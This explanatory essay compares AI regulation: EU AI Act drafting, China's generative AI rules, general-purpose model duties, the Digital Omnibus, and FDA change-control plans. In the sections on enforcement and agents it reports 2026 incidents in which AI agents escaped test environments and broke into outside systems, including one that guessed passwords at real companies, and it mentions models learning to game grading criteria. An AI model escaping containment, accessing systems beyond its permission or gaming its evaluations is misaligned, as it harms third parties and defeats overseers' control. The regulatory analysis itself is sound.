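Companies had good reason to want the change, and industry groups called the paragraph unrealistic. *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the Council's overall position as broadly "more business-friendly" than the Commission's. The Council described its revised requirements as "more technically feasible and less burdensome" and gave data quality as an example in its official summary, which is reproduced on the European Commission's *Council of EU* page.

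Those two descriptions are compatible, since correcting an impossible demand also saves money for those who would have had to meet it. But the record suggests that the technical reason mattered more for the data rule. Elsewhere in the same note, France openly said it had changed the documentation rules to give small firms and start-ups more flexibility. It gave a technical reason for changing the data rule, and the amendment went no further than that reason required, removing the guarantee of error-free data but keeping the duty to pursue it.

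Parliament's position supports the same conclusion. Its members also dropped "free of errors", although they wanted a stricter law than the Council did in several respects, including a ban without exceptions on live facial recognition in public places.

### China's draft rules for chatbots

An error in a loan file is an entry that differs from what happened. Errors are much harder to define in the text that trains a chatbot, which includes novels, jokes, opinions and articles that quote a false claim to refute it.

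On 11 April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, proposed the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (available in English from Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Article 7 required companies to guarantee the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and Article 4 required their systems' output to be "true and accurate". If a system produced something that broke the rules, Article 15 required the company to filter the output and gave it three months to prevent a recurrence through further training or similar methods.

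The draft also made companies responsible for generated content as its producers. In serious cases the regulator could suspend a service and, where no other law set a penalty, impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) traced the accuracy rules to the CAC's main concern, that people would use the technology to spread false or sensitive information and manipulate public opinion.

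### Why a text predictor cannot guarantee truth

A language model predicts likely words, and a likely sentence can be false. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a certain village bridge opened. The model was trained on many sentences that give opening dates, so it assigns nearly all the probability to years. If it hasn't memorised the right year, it might assign 4% to each of 25 plausible ones. The software then picks one at random and states it as fact, with a 96% chance of being wrong.

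This can happen even if every sentence in the training data is true. A company therefore could not have met the demands of Article 4 just by following Article 7. True texts also go out of date, for example when a country elects a new prime minister after training has finished. And the four qualities in Article 7 can conflict, because a diverse collection of opinions will contain many that are inaccurate or not objective.

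Developers can reduce the number of false answers by training a model to output "I don't know" when it is unlikely to answer correctly, connecting it to a search engine, or having a second program check its statements against sources. None of these methods guarantees true answers, since the sources may be wrong and the second program can make mistakes.

A chatbot's error rate depends on what people ask, whether the model can look things up, and how often it declines to answer. A chatbot that always declined would make no errors but would be useless. Even a very low error rate would not have complied with the Chinese draft. A service that answers 10 million questions a day with 99.9% accuracy still gives 10,000 false answers a day.

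The three-month limit was more reasonable than it looks. Sun and Zeng found the draft's term "optimization training" peculiar, because engineers normally say "fine-tuning". If the CAC meant fine-tuning, three months is usually plenty of time for a company that controls its model's weights. The requirement to *prevent* repetition was unrealistic. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the chance of an unlawful answer to a question from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. If users ask that question another million times, they will still get about ten unlawful answers.

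Sun and Zeng argued that businesses using open-source models would find retraining and several other duties difficult or even impossible, partly because the models' developers often don't fully disclose their training data. This seems too strong for retraining, since anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them without the original data. The draft also held businesses responsible if they rented access to another company's model. They would have had a worse problem, because they often can't change the weights.

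### What changed by July

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August.

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate (Article 4) | Companies must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
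| False information | Prohibited in output (Article 4) | Prohibited if false and harmful (Article 4) |
| Training data | Companies must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Article 7) | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and prevent repetition within three months (Article 15) | Promptly stop and remove it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report it (Article 14) |
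| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public (Article 6) | Only services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty (Article 20) | No separate fine (Article 21) |

The first and third rows show the same correction as in the AI Act, where a requirement to guarantee a result became a requirement to make an effort. But the final measures still hold companies responsible for generated content as its producers, and they add a duty to report unlawful output to the authorities.

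The final measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, but this may not have been a concession. A widely circulated translation of the draft suggested that the rules also covered research and development. Sun and Zeng considered that translation misleading and thought the Chinese draft already applied only to services for the public.

### Who advised the Chinese regulator

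The comment period ended on 10 May 2023. Sun and Zeng inferred what the comments probably contained from public statements by companies and legal experts. A group of seven Chinese scholars proposed requiring security assessments only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, instead of for every generative AI service. Article 17 of the final measures does this, and it is the closest match between known advice and the final text. However, it concerns the scope of the rules rather than the truth of chatbot output.

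Industry representatives and practising lawyers doubted that a company could ensure the authenticity of its training data, because developers use text from the open internet and synthetic data (data generated by software). They were right, and the new wording of Article 7 meets their objection. But many of them worked for or advised the companies that would have had to comply, so the technical advice and the industry pressure came partly from the same people.

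Economic policy also contributed to this change. While the CAC was still revising the draft, Sun and Zeng pointed out that other ministries, including the science and industry ministries, were responsible for promoting AI. A research institute under the industry ministry had just introduced China's first standards for assessing generative AI products, drafted with help from more than 40 organisations, including the technology companies Baidu and SenseTime. The heads of both ministries and of the state economic planning agency signed the final measures. The translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China* shows that Article 1 now also cites the law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis. The April draft did not mention that law.

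Technical objections can explain why the guarantees of truth disappeared, but not why the fine did, and they only partly explain the loss of the three-month limit. To fix only the technical problem, the CAC could have kept the deadline for a round of fine-tuning and deleted the promise that the output would never recur. Economic policy is the more likely reason the fine and the deadline were dropped. The evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations for the change to the accuracy clauses, because the technical objection was sound and the ministries responsible for growth had their own reasons to accept it.

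It is also unclear whether the CAC believed a chatbot could be made to tell only the truth. Article 15 of the draft set out what to do when a system broke the rules, so the drafters expected failures. They may have intended companies to answer for every false statement, including those no one could have prevented. Product liability law often similarly makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if they were careful, which gives them a reason to keep improving their products.

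That defence is weaker for these two drafts, because neither was mainly about compensating people for harm. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must meet Article 10 before it can be sold, so a literal reading of the 2021 wording would have banned every such system trained on a realistic amount of data. The Chinese draft made a single false sentence a violation even if it hurt nobody. Every chatbot produces false sentences, so the regulator would have had grounds to act against any chatbot company it chose.

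## The EU AI Act and systems without a single purpose

The final version of Article 10 requires data to be as complete as possible "in view of the intended purpose". Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on this *intended purpose*, which is the use that a system's provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

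The idea comes from EU product-safety law. The maker of a lift knows that it will carry people between floors, so the maker can calculate the load, test the brakes and certify the lift before anyone uses it. Applying this method to AI rests on the technical assumption that every system has a purpose that its provider knows before selling the system.

### From a purpose to a list of duties

Suppose a company sells software that ranks CVs for warehouse jobs. It states that purpose and checks it against the Act's lists. Article 5 bans a few uses. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including education, policing and employment, and another list covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Screening job applications falls under employment, so the CV tool is high-risk. A spam filter is on none of these lists, so its provider has almost no duties under the Act.

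High-risk tools come with a fixed set of duties. The company has to manage risks, check its data, keep logs and documentation, write instructions, let people oversee the tool, and make it suitably accurate. It works out how to do this from the tool's stated purpose. Its data should represent the people who apply for warehouse work. It can measure accuracy on, for example, 500 old applications that experienced recruiters have judged. A recruiter who can overrule the ranking will oversee the tool. For a recruitment tool, the company then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and starts selling.

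This scheme suited most of the machine learning that existed when the Commission adopted it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that traditional models needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task. The paper cites a model that detected brain tumours well in one medical centre's scans but much less well in similar scans from another, so "detecting brain tumours" is, if anything, too broad a description of what it can do.

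### The same steps for a general model

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and offers it to the public as a chatbot. The chatbot can rank CVs, although nobody built it for that. The developer could state its purpose as "answering questions and generating text". Annex III doesn't list this purpose, so the chatbot isn't high-risk, and the 2021 proposal would have required the developer to do little more than make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. A recruiter then pastes in 200 CVs and asks for the best ten. The applicants face the same risks as with the specialised tool, but nobody has tested the chatbot for ranking CVs.

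If the developer instead listed everything the model might do, it would have to meet the high-risk duties in all eight areas of Annex III. One test set for each area in each of the EU's 24 official languages would make 192, many for uses that might never occur. The developer also could not say whether its data was representative, because that depends on which people the model will be used to judge.

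A third possibility is to give the duties to the recruiter, or to a small firm that builds a CV tool on top of the model. They know the purpose, but they have never seen the training data and often can't change the weights. Gstrein and colleagues write that general-purpose AI is hard to place in any of the Act's risk categories because it has no specific purpose.

The assumption that an AI system has a single purpose was true of most AI products in April 2021, but not all. OpenAI had been offering outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 since June 2020, and people were already using it to translate, summarise and answer questions. The proposal was therefore wrong about general-purpose systems, which were then a small part of the market but soon became the best-known part.

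### How the wording changed

| Text | Key words | Result for a general chatbot or its model |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | High-risk systems are "intended to be used" for a listed purpose | Usually no high-risk duties |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | General-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose" | Outside the Act until someone gives it a high-risk use |
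| French draft, May 2022 | "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions" | Covered by new articles of its own |
| Council, December 2022 | Systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" | High-risk duties, in a form to be settled later |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Models "designed for generality of output" | Duties for the model, whatever its use |
| Final Act, 2024 | Models that display "significant generality" | Duties for the model, with more for the most capable |

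The first recorded objection in this history came in August 2021, during a public consultation on the proposed Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and other groups warned that the proposal did not address models that cut across its high-risk categories. This account comes from *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk works for the institute and helped to shape the rules.

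Slovenia, then chairing the Council, drew on written contributions from 18 member states for its draft, according to its Council progress report. The draft proposed an exemption for general-purpose AI, and Uuk describes it as the earliest hint that such AI might need its own treatment. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the reasoning that a system able to recognise speech, translate and answer questions has no intended purpose in the Act's sense. Under a new Article 52a, selling such a system would therefore not bring it under the Act unless it was used in a high-risk application.

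This reading of the proposal was logical, but it left the whole burden on the customer. The Brussels Privacy Hub commentary *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* pointed out that the draft excluded all general-purpose systems from the Act's scope.

France, which chaired next, reversed the approach. Its May 2022 draft (Council of the EU, 2022) replaced the Slovenian recital and added Articles 4a to 4c. It defined general-purpose systems by what the provider intends them to do, rather than by what they are "able to" do, as Slovenia had. This made generality itself a kind of intended purpose, so the drafters could give the provider duties within the framework of product law.

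The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022 (Council, *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement*, 2024). Under this position, general-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adapted those requirements in implementing acts, which are detailed rules it issues once a law has passed (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*). Article 4c exempted providers from these duties if they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions in good faith, which a chatbot company could have tried to do with one sentence in its terms of use (article text reproduced by Digital Watch).

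Parliament's position of June 2023 dropped the link to high-risk uses and created separate duties for *foundation models*, its term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of Parliament's members, who described the aim as covering the "holistic value chain". Developers would have to look for risks and test a model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity before anyone knew its final application.

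General-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects in that autumn's trilogues. France, whose officials had drafted the first duties in 2022, now had its own language-model company to protect, Mistral, founded in April 2023. The negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour session. It kept Parliament's central idea, that duties apply to a model however it is used, but dropped the term "foundation model". In a note from the final weeks, the presidency of the Council of the EU argued that such rules needed more centralised oversight, so the Commission's new AI Office would enforce them while national authorities supervised most AI systems.

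### Did ChatGPT catch legislators unprepared?

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems "surprised" EU legislators that year, and they call Parliament's June text the first draft that fully took account of general-purpose AI. Uuk disagrees with critics who say that ChatGPT exposed an obsolete law, arguing that legislators already knew about the gap and that ChatGPT only made it "politically impossible to ignore".

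The dates support Uuk's account. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted a text with articles on general-purpose AI, but the first version of those articles dated from half a year earlier. Uuk's employer gave the August 2021 warning, so Uuk has a reason to stress it, but the Slovenian draft confirms that the problem had reached the Council within three months of the warning.

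The early drafts support the other reading. Until ChatGPT appeared, every draft treated a general model as a possible component of a high-risk system. The first exempted it, and the Council's version postponed the duties and offered an easy way to avoid them. Legislators wrote duties for the model itself only after ChatGPT appeared. They had noticed early that general models didn't fit the Act's categories, but until then they had not decided that such a model could be dangerous enough to regulate before anyone chose a use for it.

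A single recital in November 2021 was enough to remove the mistaken assumption that an AI system has one purpose. The duties that followed reflect a separate political decision to supervise the companies that build the most capable models. Better technical advice in April 2021 would not necessarily have led to that decision.

### The duties that resulted

Providers of general-purpose AI models now have to keep technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models have only the last two duties. If a model has "systemic risk", meaning risks on the scale of a whole society, its provider must also evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers, even if the model is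 open-source. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

None of these duties requires the provider to predict how the model will be used. The chatbot's developer can document how it trained the model without knowing that a recruiter will paste CVs into the chatbot.

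The old scheme still applies to the recruiter, however. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of its provider. The article doesn't make clear whether pasting CVs into a chatbot counts as such a change. If it does, a ten-person company could take on the duties of a software manufacturer. The chatbot's original provider would then have to help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The provider, which understands the model, can thus still use its terms of use to shift work to a company that doesn't, much as it could under the Council's 2022 text.

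The duties for models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks and remove a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

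The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It then turned to two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

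OpenAI also failed to file a report that the Act required about an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. The Commission has admitted this, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). By early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). After four months of enforcement, the AI Office has shown that it can ask detailed questions, but not yet that it can make a provider change a model.

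### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is the first major revision of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) summarises it. The European Parliament and Council gave different reasons for the revision's main parts.

| Change | Reason in the recitals |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties start in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Late standards, guidance and national authorities, and a risk of much higher costs |
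| Companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer "ensure" a sufficient level | One strict duty doesn't suit every company, and it burdens small firms |
| A narrower definition of "safety component", which decides whether AI in many products is high-risk | The old definition could cover systems that pose no safety risk |
| A ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Such systems have spread since 2024 |
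| The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model | More coherent enforcement |

The postponement is the largest change, and good evidence supports the official explanation. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as the contact point. The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026 on classifying high-risk systems, but these were still a draft when the Omnibus was being completed, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

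Cost seems to explain most of the smaller changes. The Omnibus extends simplified paperwork from small firms to medium-large ones, and it moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main rules and into the EU's machinery law. Legislators come closest to admitting a drafting mistake when they write that the old definition of safety components lacked the "necessary clarity", but that mistake concerned the scope of a legal category, not how a model works.

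Technical difficulty may still explain why the standards are late. Turning "an appropriate level of accuracy" into a test for every kind of high-risk system is hard, and legislators may have underestimated how long a committee would need to do it. The recitals mention the delay but not its cause.

The Commission designed the duties for systems with a clear purpose first, but they won't apply until the end of 2027. The duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations, came into force on schedule. One likely reason is that a single office enforces the general-purpose duties and companies could use the Code of Practice without waiting for standards, whereas the high-risk rules depend on authorities in 27 countries.

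The Omnibus also relies more heavily on intended purpose in product law, but the ban on sexual images can apply without a bad purpose. In product law, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, though a component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component. The ban covers systems intended to produce the prohibited images, and also those for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and safeguards are lacking. A company that sells a general image generator therefore can't defend itself by saying that it meant the product for something else.

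### Agents that choose their own subtasks

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, splits it into steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment to carry them out. Suppose a company asks an agent to clear an inbox of 900 messages. The agent finds 60 job applications among them, writes a short program to score them, forwards ten to a manager and sends the other 50 applicants a rejection.

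The provider sold the agent as an office assistant, a use Annex III doesn't list, and the company wanted its inbox tidied. Neither chose to screen CVs, but the agent built a CV-screening tool and used it, perhaps for two minutes, to reject 50 people. The Act fixes a system's risk class before it is sold, but here the high-risk use arises while the system is running. Treating every capable agent as high-risk would again require the 192 test sets.

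The Omnibus's second test offers a better approach. An inspector could give the agent 100 inboxes containing job applications and count how often it rejects someone on its own. If it does so 40 times, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, whatever the provider wrote in the instructions. The provider should then have to add a safeguard, such as passing all applications to a person. This works only for outcomes that legislators or inspectors have thought of beforehand. Legislators could name sexual images in the ban because they already knew about them.

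The incidents of 2026 were harder to anticipate. In one, which Google disclosed in September, a Gemini model taking a cybersecurity test got into the systems of three real companies by finding information online and guessing passwords. According to Soares, the model treated those systems as part of the test. Its assignment was clear, but no one could have predicted from it which computers the model would enter.

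Those incidents also raised doubts about a second concept from product law, "placing on the market". Product rules can mostly begin to apply at the point of sale because a lift that hasn't left the factory can't injure the public, but an AI agent with an internet connection can do harm during a test. The Commission told Soares that the duties for models with systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The Act also exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether an internal test counts as research.

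The Commission's reading fits the technology better, since a duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model would be of little use if it began only at release. But the exemption is in the text, and a court may give it more weight than the Commission does. Gori also mentioned the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets manufacturers plead that they lost control of a product unwillingly. It is unclear whether that defence should help a company whose agent escaped through a gap in the company's own test environment.

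The Omnibus mentions agents only in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the kinds of AI an inspection body is competent to assess. The annex puts "Agentic AI" in a category of emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". An inspector with that code may examine an agent in a high-risk system, but the code doesn't help anyone decide whether the inbox assistant is a high-risk system.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should specify what they can require after an incident. He suggested restricting a model's internet access until its provider has dealt with the safety problems. Such an order limits what an agent can reach, so the AI Office could enforce it without first determining the agent's purpose.

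## Approving systems that change after approval

A certified lift stays the same, apart from wear, unless someone rebuilds it. Laws that require a check before sale depend on this, because the check's results are supposed to hold for the product buyers will use. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on newer approval methods, says that traditional methods of approving medical software also assume a system stays unchanged throughout its life.

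### Four ways an approved system can change

The lender could let its four-weight model *learn during use*. The software would adjust the weights whenever a borrower repaid or defaulted, so Friday's model would differ from Monday's without anyone deciding to change it. With *periodic retraining*, the lender would instead collect a year of new records, train a new version, test it and then switch to it.

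The lender might also rent a language model from another company to write its refusal letters. If that company replaces the model with a newer one under the same product name, the letters can change overnight without the lender doing anything.

A model can also behave differently because something outside it has changed. Suppose the credit agency starts recording late phone bills as missed payments. The applicant from the earlier example got the loan once the bank's mistake was corrected. If they also paid a phone bill late in the past year, the same weights would now produce a refusal.

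A rule that requires a new check whenever the seller modifies the product works for periodic retraining. For a model that learns during use, it could require a new check after every adjustment. Sellers may not notice another company's update, and the rule wouldn't cover a change in a credit agency's records, because nobody has modified the product. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a frozen medical model gradually becomes less accurate as new kinds of patient, clinical practice and measurement appear, so banning modifications wouldn't solve the problem either.

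### The American rule for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks many medical devices before companies may sell them. Under one common route, the 510(k) notification, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. High-risk devices need a fuller review, premarket approval. A third route, De Novo, is for devices that have no predicate and don't need premarket approval.

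The FDA's letter clearing a lung-scan program restates the old rule that a manufacturer must submit a new notification for a major change to the device's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness (FDA, 2025). The regulation's examples are changes in "design, material, chemical composition, energy source, or manufacturing process", which suggests that its drafters had physical products in mind.

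The rule was based on the assumption that manufacturers change their devices occasionally and deliberately, and can wait for an answer each time. That was reasonable for an X-ray machine. But a company that significantly improved its software every month would need twelve submissions a year, and the simplest way to avoid them was to sell a model that never changed.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

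In April 2019 the FDA invited comments on its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* software, a discussion paper in which it acknowledged that the traditional regulatory system "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". An *adaptive* algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The AI devices the FDA had authorised until then typically used *locked* algorithms, which do not change with use and always give the same result for the same input.

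A locked algorithm can be complex. The FDA's examples include lookup tables, decision trees and "complex classifiers", so a model with millions of weights is locked if its weights are fixed and its output involves no randomness. The distinction between locked and learning algorithms doesn't fit chatbots well. A chatbot whose weights are fixed isn't learning, but it isn't locked either, because it can give different answers to the same question.

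The FDA also divided adaptation into a *learning* stage, when the algorithm derives a change from new cases, and an *update* stage, when the new version goes into use. This was the more useful distinction, because someone can test the new version between the two stages, before it affects patients.

*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) quotes Babic and co-authors' 2019 wording of the legal and ethical question of whether a regulator should authorise only the version it has examined or an algorithm that can go on learning. The FDA proposed a middle option, in which a manufacturer could submit a plan with its device, describing the changes it expected and how it would make and test them. If the FDA accepted the plan, the manufacturer could make those changes and simply record them. Any change outside the plan might need another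 review.

The plan had to stay close to the original product. In the FDA's example, a company whose software uses skin images to manage scar healing could not use its plan to turn the software into a melanoma detector. The agency warned that it might need new legal powers to carry out the whole proposal.

### What Congress added in 2022

Congress supplied those powers on 29 December 2022, in a large spending act. Under the new section 515C, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change consistent with a *predetermined change control plan* that the FDA has approved or cleared. The section covers medical devices in general and doesn't mention AI.

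The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't excuse a poor first version by promising a better one. Only the version the FDA reviewed can serve as a predicate. Otherwise, a competitor could win clearance by showing its product equivalent to a later version of someone else's that the agency had never examined.

Congress left other safeguards to the FDA's discretion. The agency may, but does not have to, require performance standards for the changed versions, new labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

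The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It covers both updates that software makes automatically and updates that people make. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025.

| Change | Old rule | Change plan |
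|---|---|---|
| Learning during use | New submission for each significant change | Allowed if the plan covers automatic updates |
| Periodic retraining | New submission for each significant change | Allowed within the plan's limits |
| Another company's update | New submission if significant, but the device maker may not notice | Allowed only if the device maker foresaw it and can test it |
| Changed surroundings | No submission, since nobody changed the device | Outside the plan, unless the maker responds with an update |

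### Fibresolve's plan

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It gives one of two results, "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", which specialists consider along with other evidence. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 and cleared a change plan for it on 7 November 2025.

According to the FDA's public summary, the plan lets Imvaria alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs other than images, such as age, sex and breathing tests. Imvaria must keep the CT scan as an input and can't change the device's intended use or the patients it is for. Each new version must perform at least about as well as the one before it, judged by the statistical standards used for the original device. If Imvaria departs from the plan in a way that could significantly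 affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new clearance, and selling the changed device without one is illegal.

Imvaria has already updated its system. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared version 1 with version 2, which adds age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. Both versions analysed scans of the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

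| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it wrongly flagged | 29 of 217 (13.4%) | 26 of 217 (12.0%) |

These differences could be due to chance. But the plan required only evidence that version 2 was not much worse. The researchers estimated that the true change in the share of sick patients flagged was between a loss of 1.2 percentage points and a gain of 9.1. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points, so version 2 passed easily.

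That margin could be dangerous if it were the only test. With similar uncertainty, an update that lost four points could pass, because the worst plausible loss would be about nine. Three such updates in a row, each compared only with the previous version, would reduce the share of sick patients flagged from 41% to 29%. Fibresolve's plan guards against this by also requiring every version to meet the standards set for the original. In the study, these included flagging more than 30% of patients with the disease and leaving more than 80% of the others unflagged.

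The choice of patients is a more serious weakness. Their scans date from 2005 to 2018, and the FDA warned in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* that results from them might not hold for modern equipment. The agency saw only a "small probable benefit" in the original device and required a study using modern scans after it went on sale. Imvaria then tested version 2 on the same old scans. Reusing the same patients costs less and makes the comparison fairer, because differences between patients can't explain the result. But it can't show how well either version works with modern scanners. And if a company tried twenty updates on the same 300 patients and kept the best, that update's result would be partly due to luck.

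In 2019 the FDA expected manufacturers to report periodically on their updates and their devices' performance. Neither the clearance letter nor the public summary for Fibresolve contains a reporting duty specific to the plan, although the full plan may. Like other manufacturers, Imvaria must keep records of its changes and report harmful incidents.

### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024 had a change plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. Medical Device Network (2025) put the total of authorised AI devices, with or without plans, at 1,250.

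These figures count permissions to make updates, which companies don't have to use. A plan is "something that you're hoping to pursue, but it's not set in stone," said Sonja Fulmer, a deputy director at the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, as quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. There is also little evidence on how updated systems perform. In the Fibresolve study, a modest update made under a plan led to no apparent loss of accuracy on one set of scans, but the study didn't measure whether patients received better care.

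### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system goes on learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained this exception, so its drafters did not assume that a system stays the same after approval.

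The main difference from the American system is who examines the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the provider of a recruitment tool both writes the plan and decides whether it is good enough. An authority may look at the documents later, but by then the provider could have released several updates under a vague plan.

AI medical devices must also comply with the EU's older Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent exception. An update can therefore require a new assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell static models. The reform would introduce change plans, but only for changes that a manufacturer can predict when it applies, and manufacturers of innovative devices often cannot predict them.

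General-purpose models need a different rule because thousands of companies may modify the same one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission proposed that a company modifying someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the limit would be 10^24, and a hospital that fine-tuned the model with 10^20 would be far below it. A company above the limit has a provider's duties only for its modification. If the original developer updates the model, the Commission treats the result as a later version of the same model, so the developer has to keep its documentation current.

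The guideline spares small firms from having to document a model they didn't build. But it measures the work that went into a change rather than the effect on the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning through a public service, for example, was enough to make ChatGPT recite parts of *New York Times* articles.

### Why the plans suit chatbots less well

Fibresolve's maker decides when the model changes, and the software can give only two results. The two versions gave different results for 10 of the 300 patients, so a specialist could review all 10 cases in an afternoon.

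Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and its maker wants to test an update just as thoroughly. If the questions fall into 500 types and each type needs 300 test cases, clinicians have to grade 150,000 answers. At two minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Clinicians would also have to grade more than one answer per question, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

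A manufacturer could have a second language model grade the answers, or even choose which update to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that models trained on medical grading criteria learn to score well on them without giving better answers. It notes that the FDA has not specified what evidence it would want for a change selected by an AI judge, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change. That seems sensible, but it would bring back much of the work the AI judge was supposed to save.

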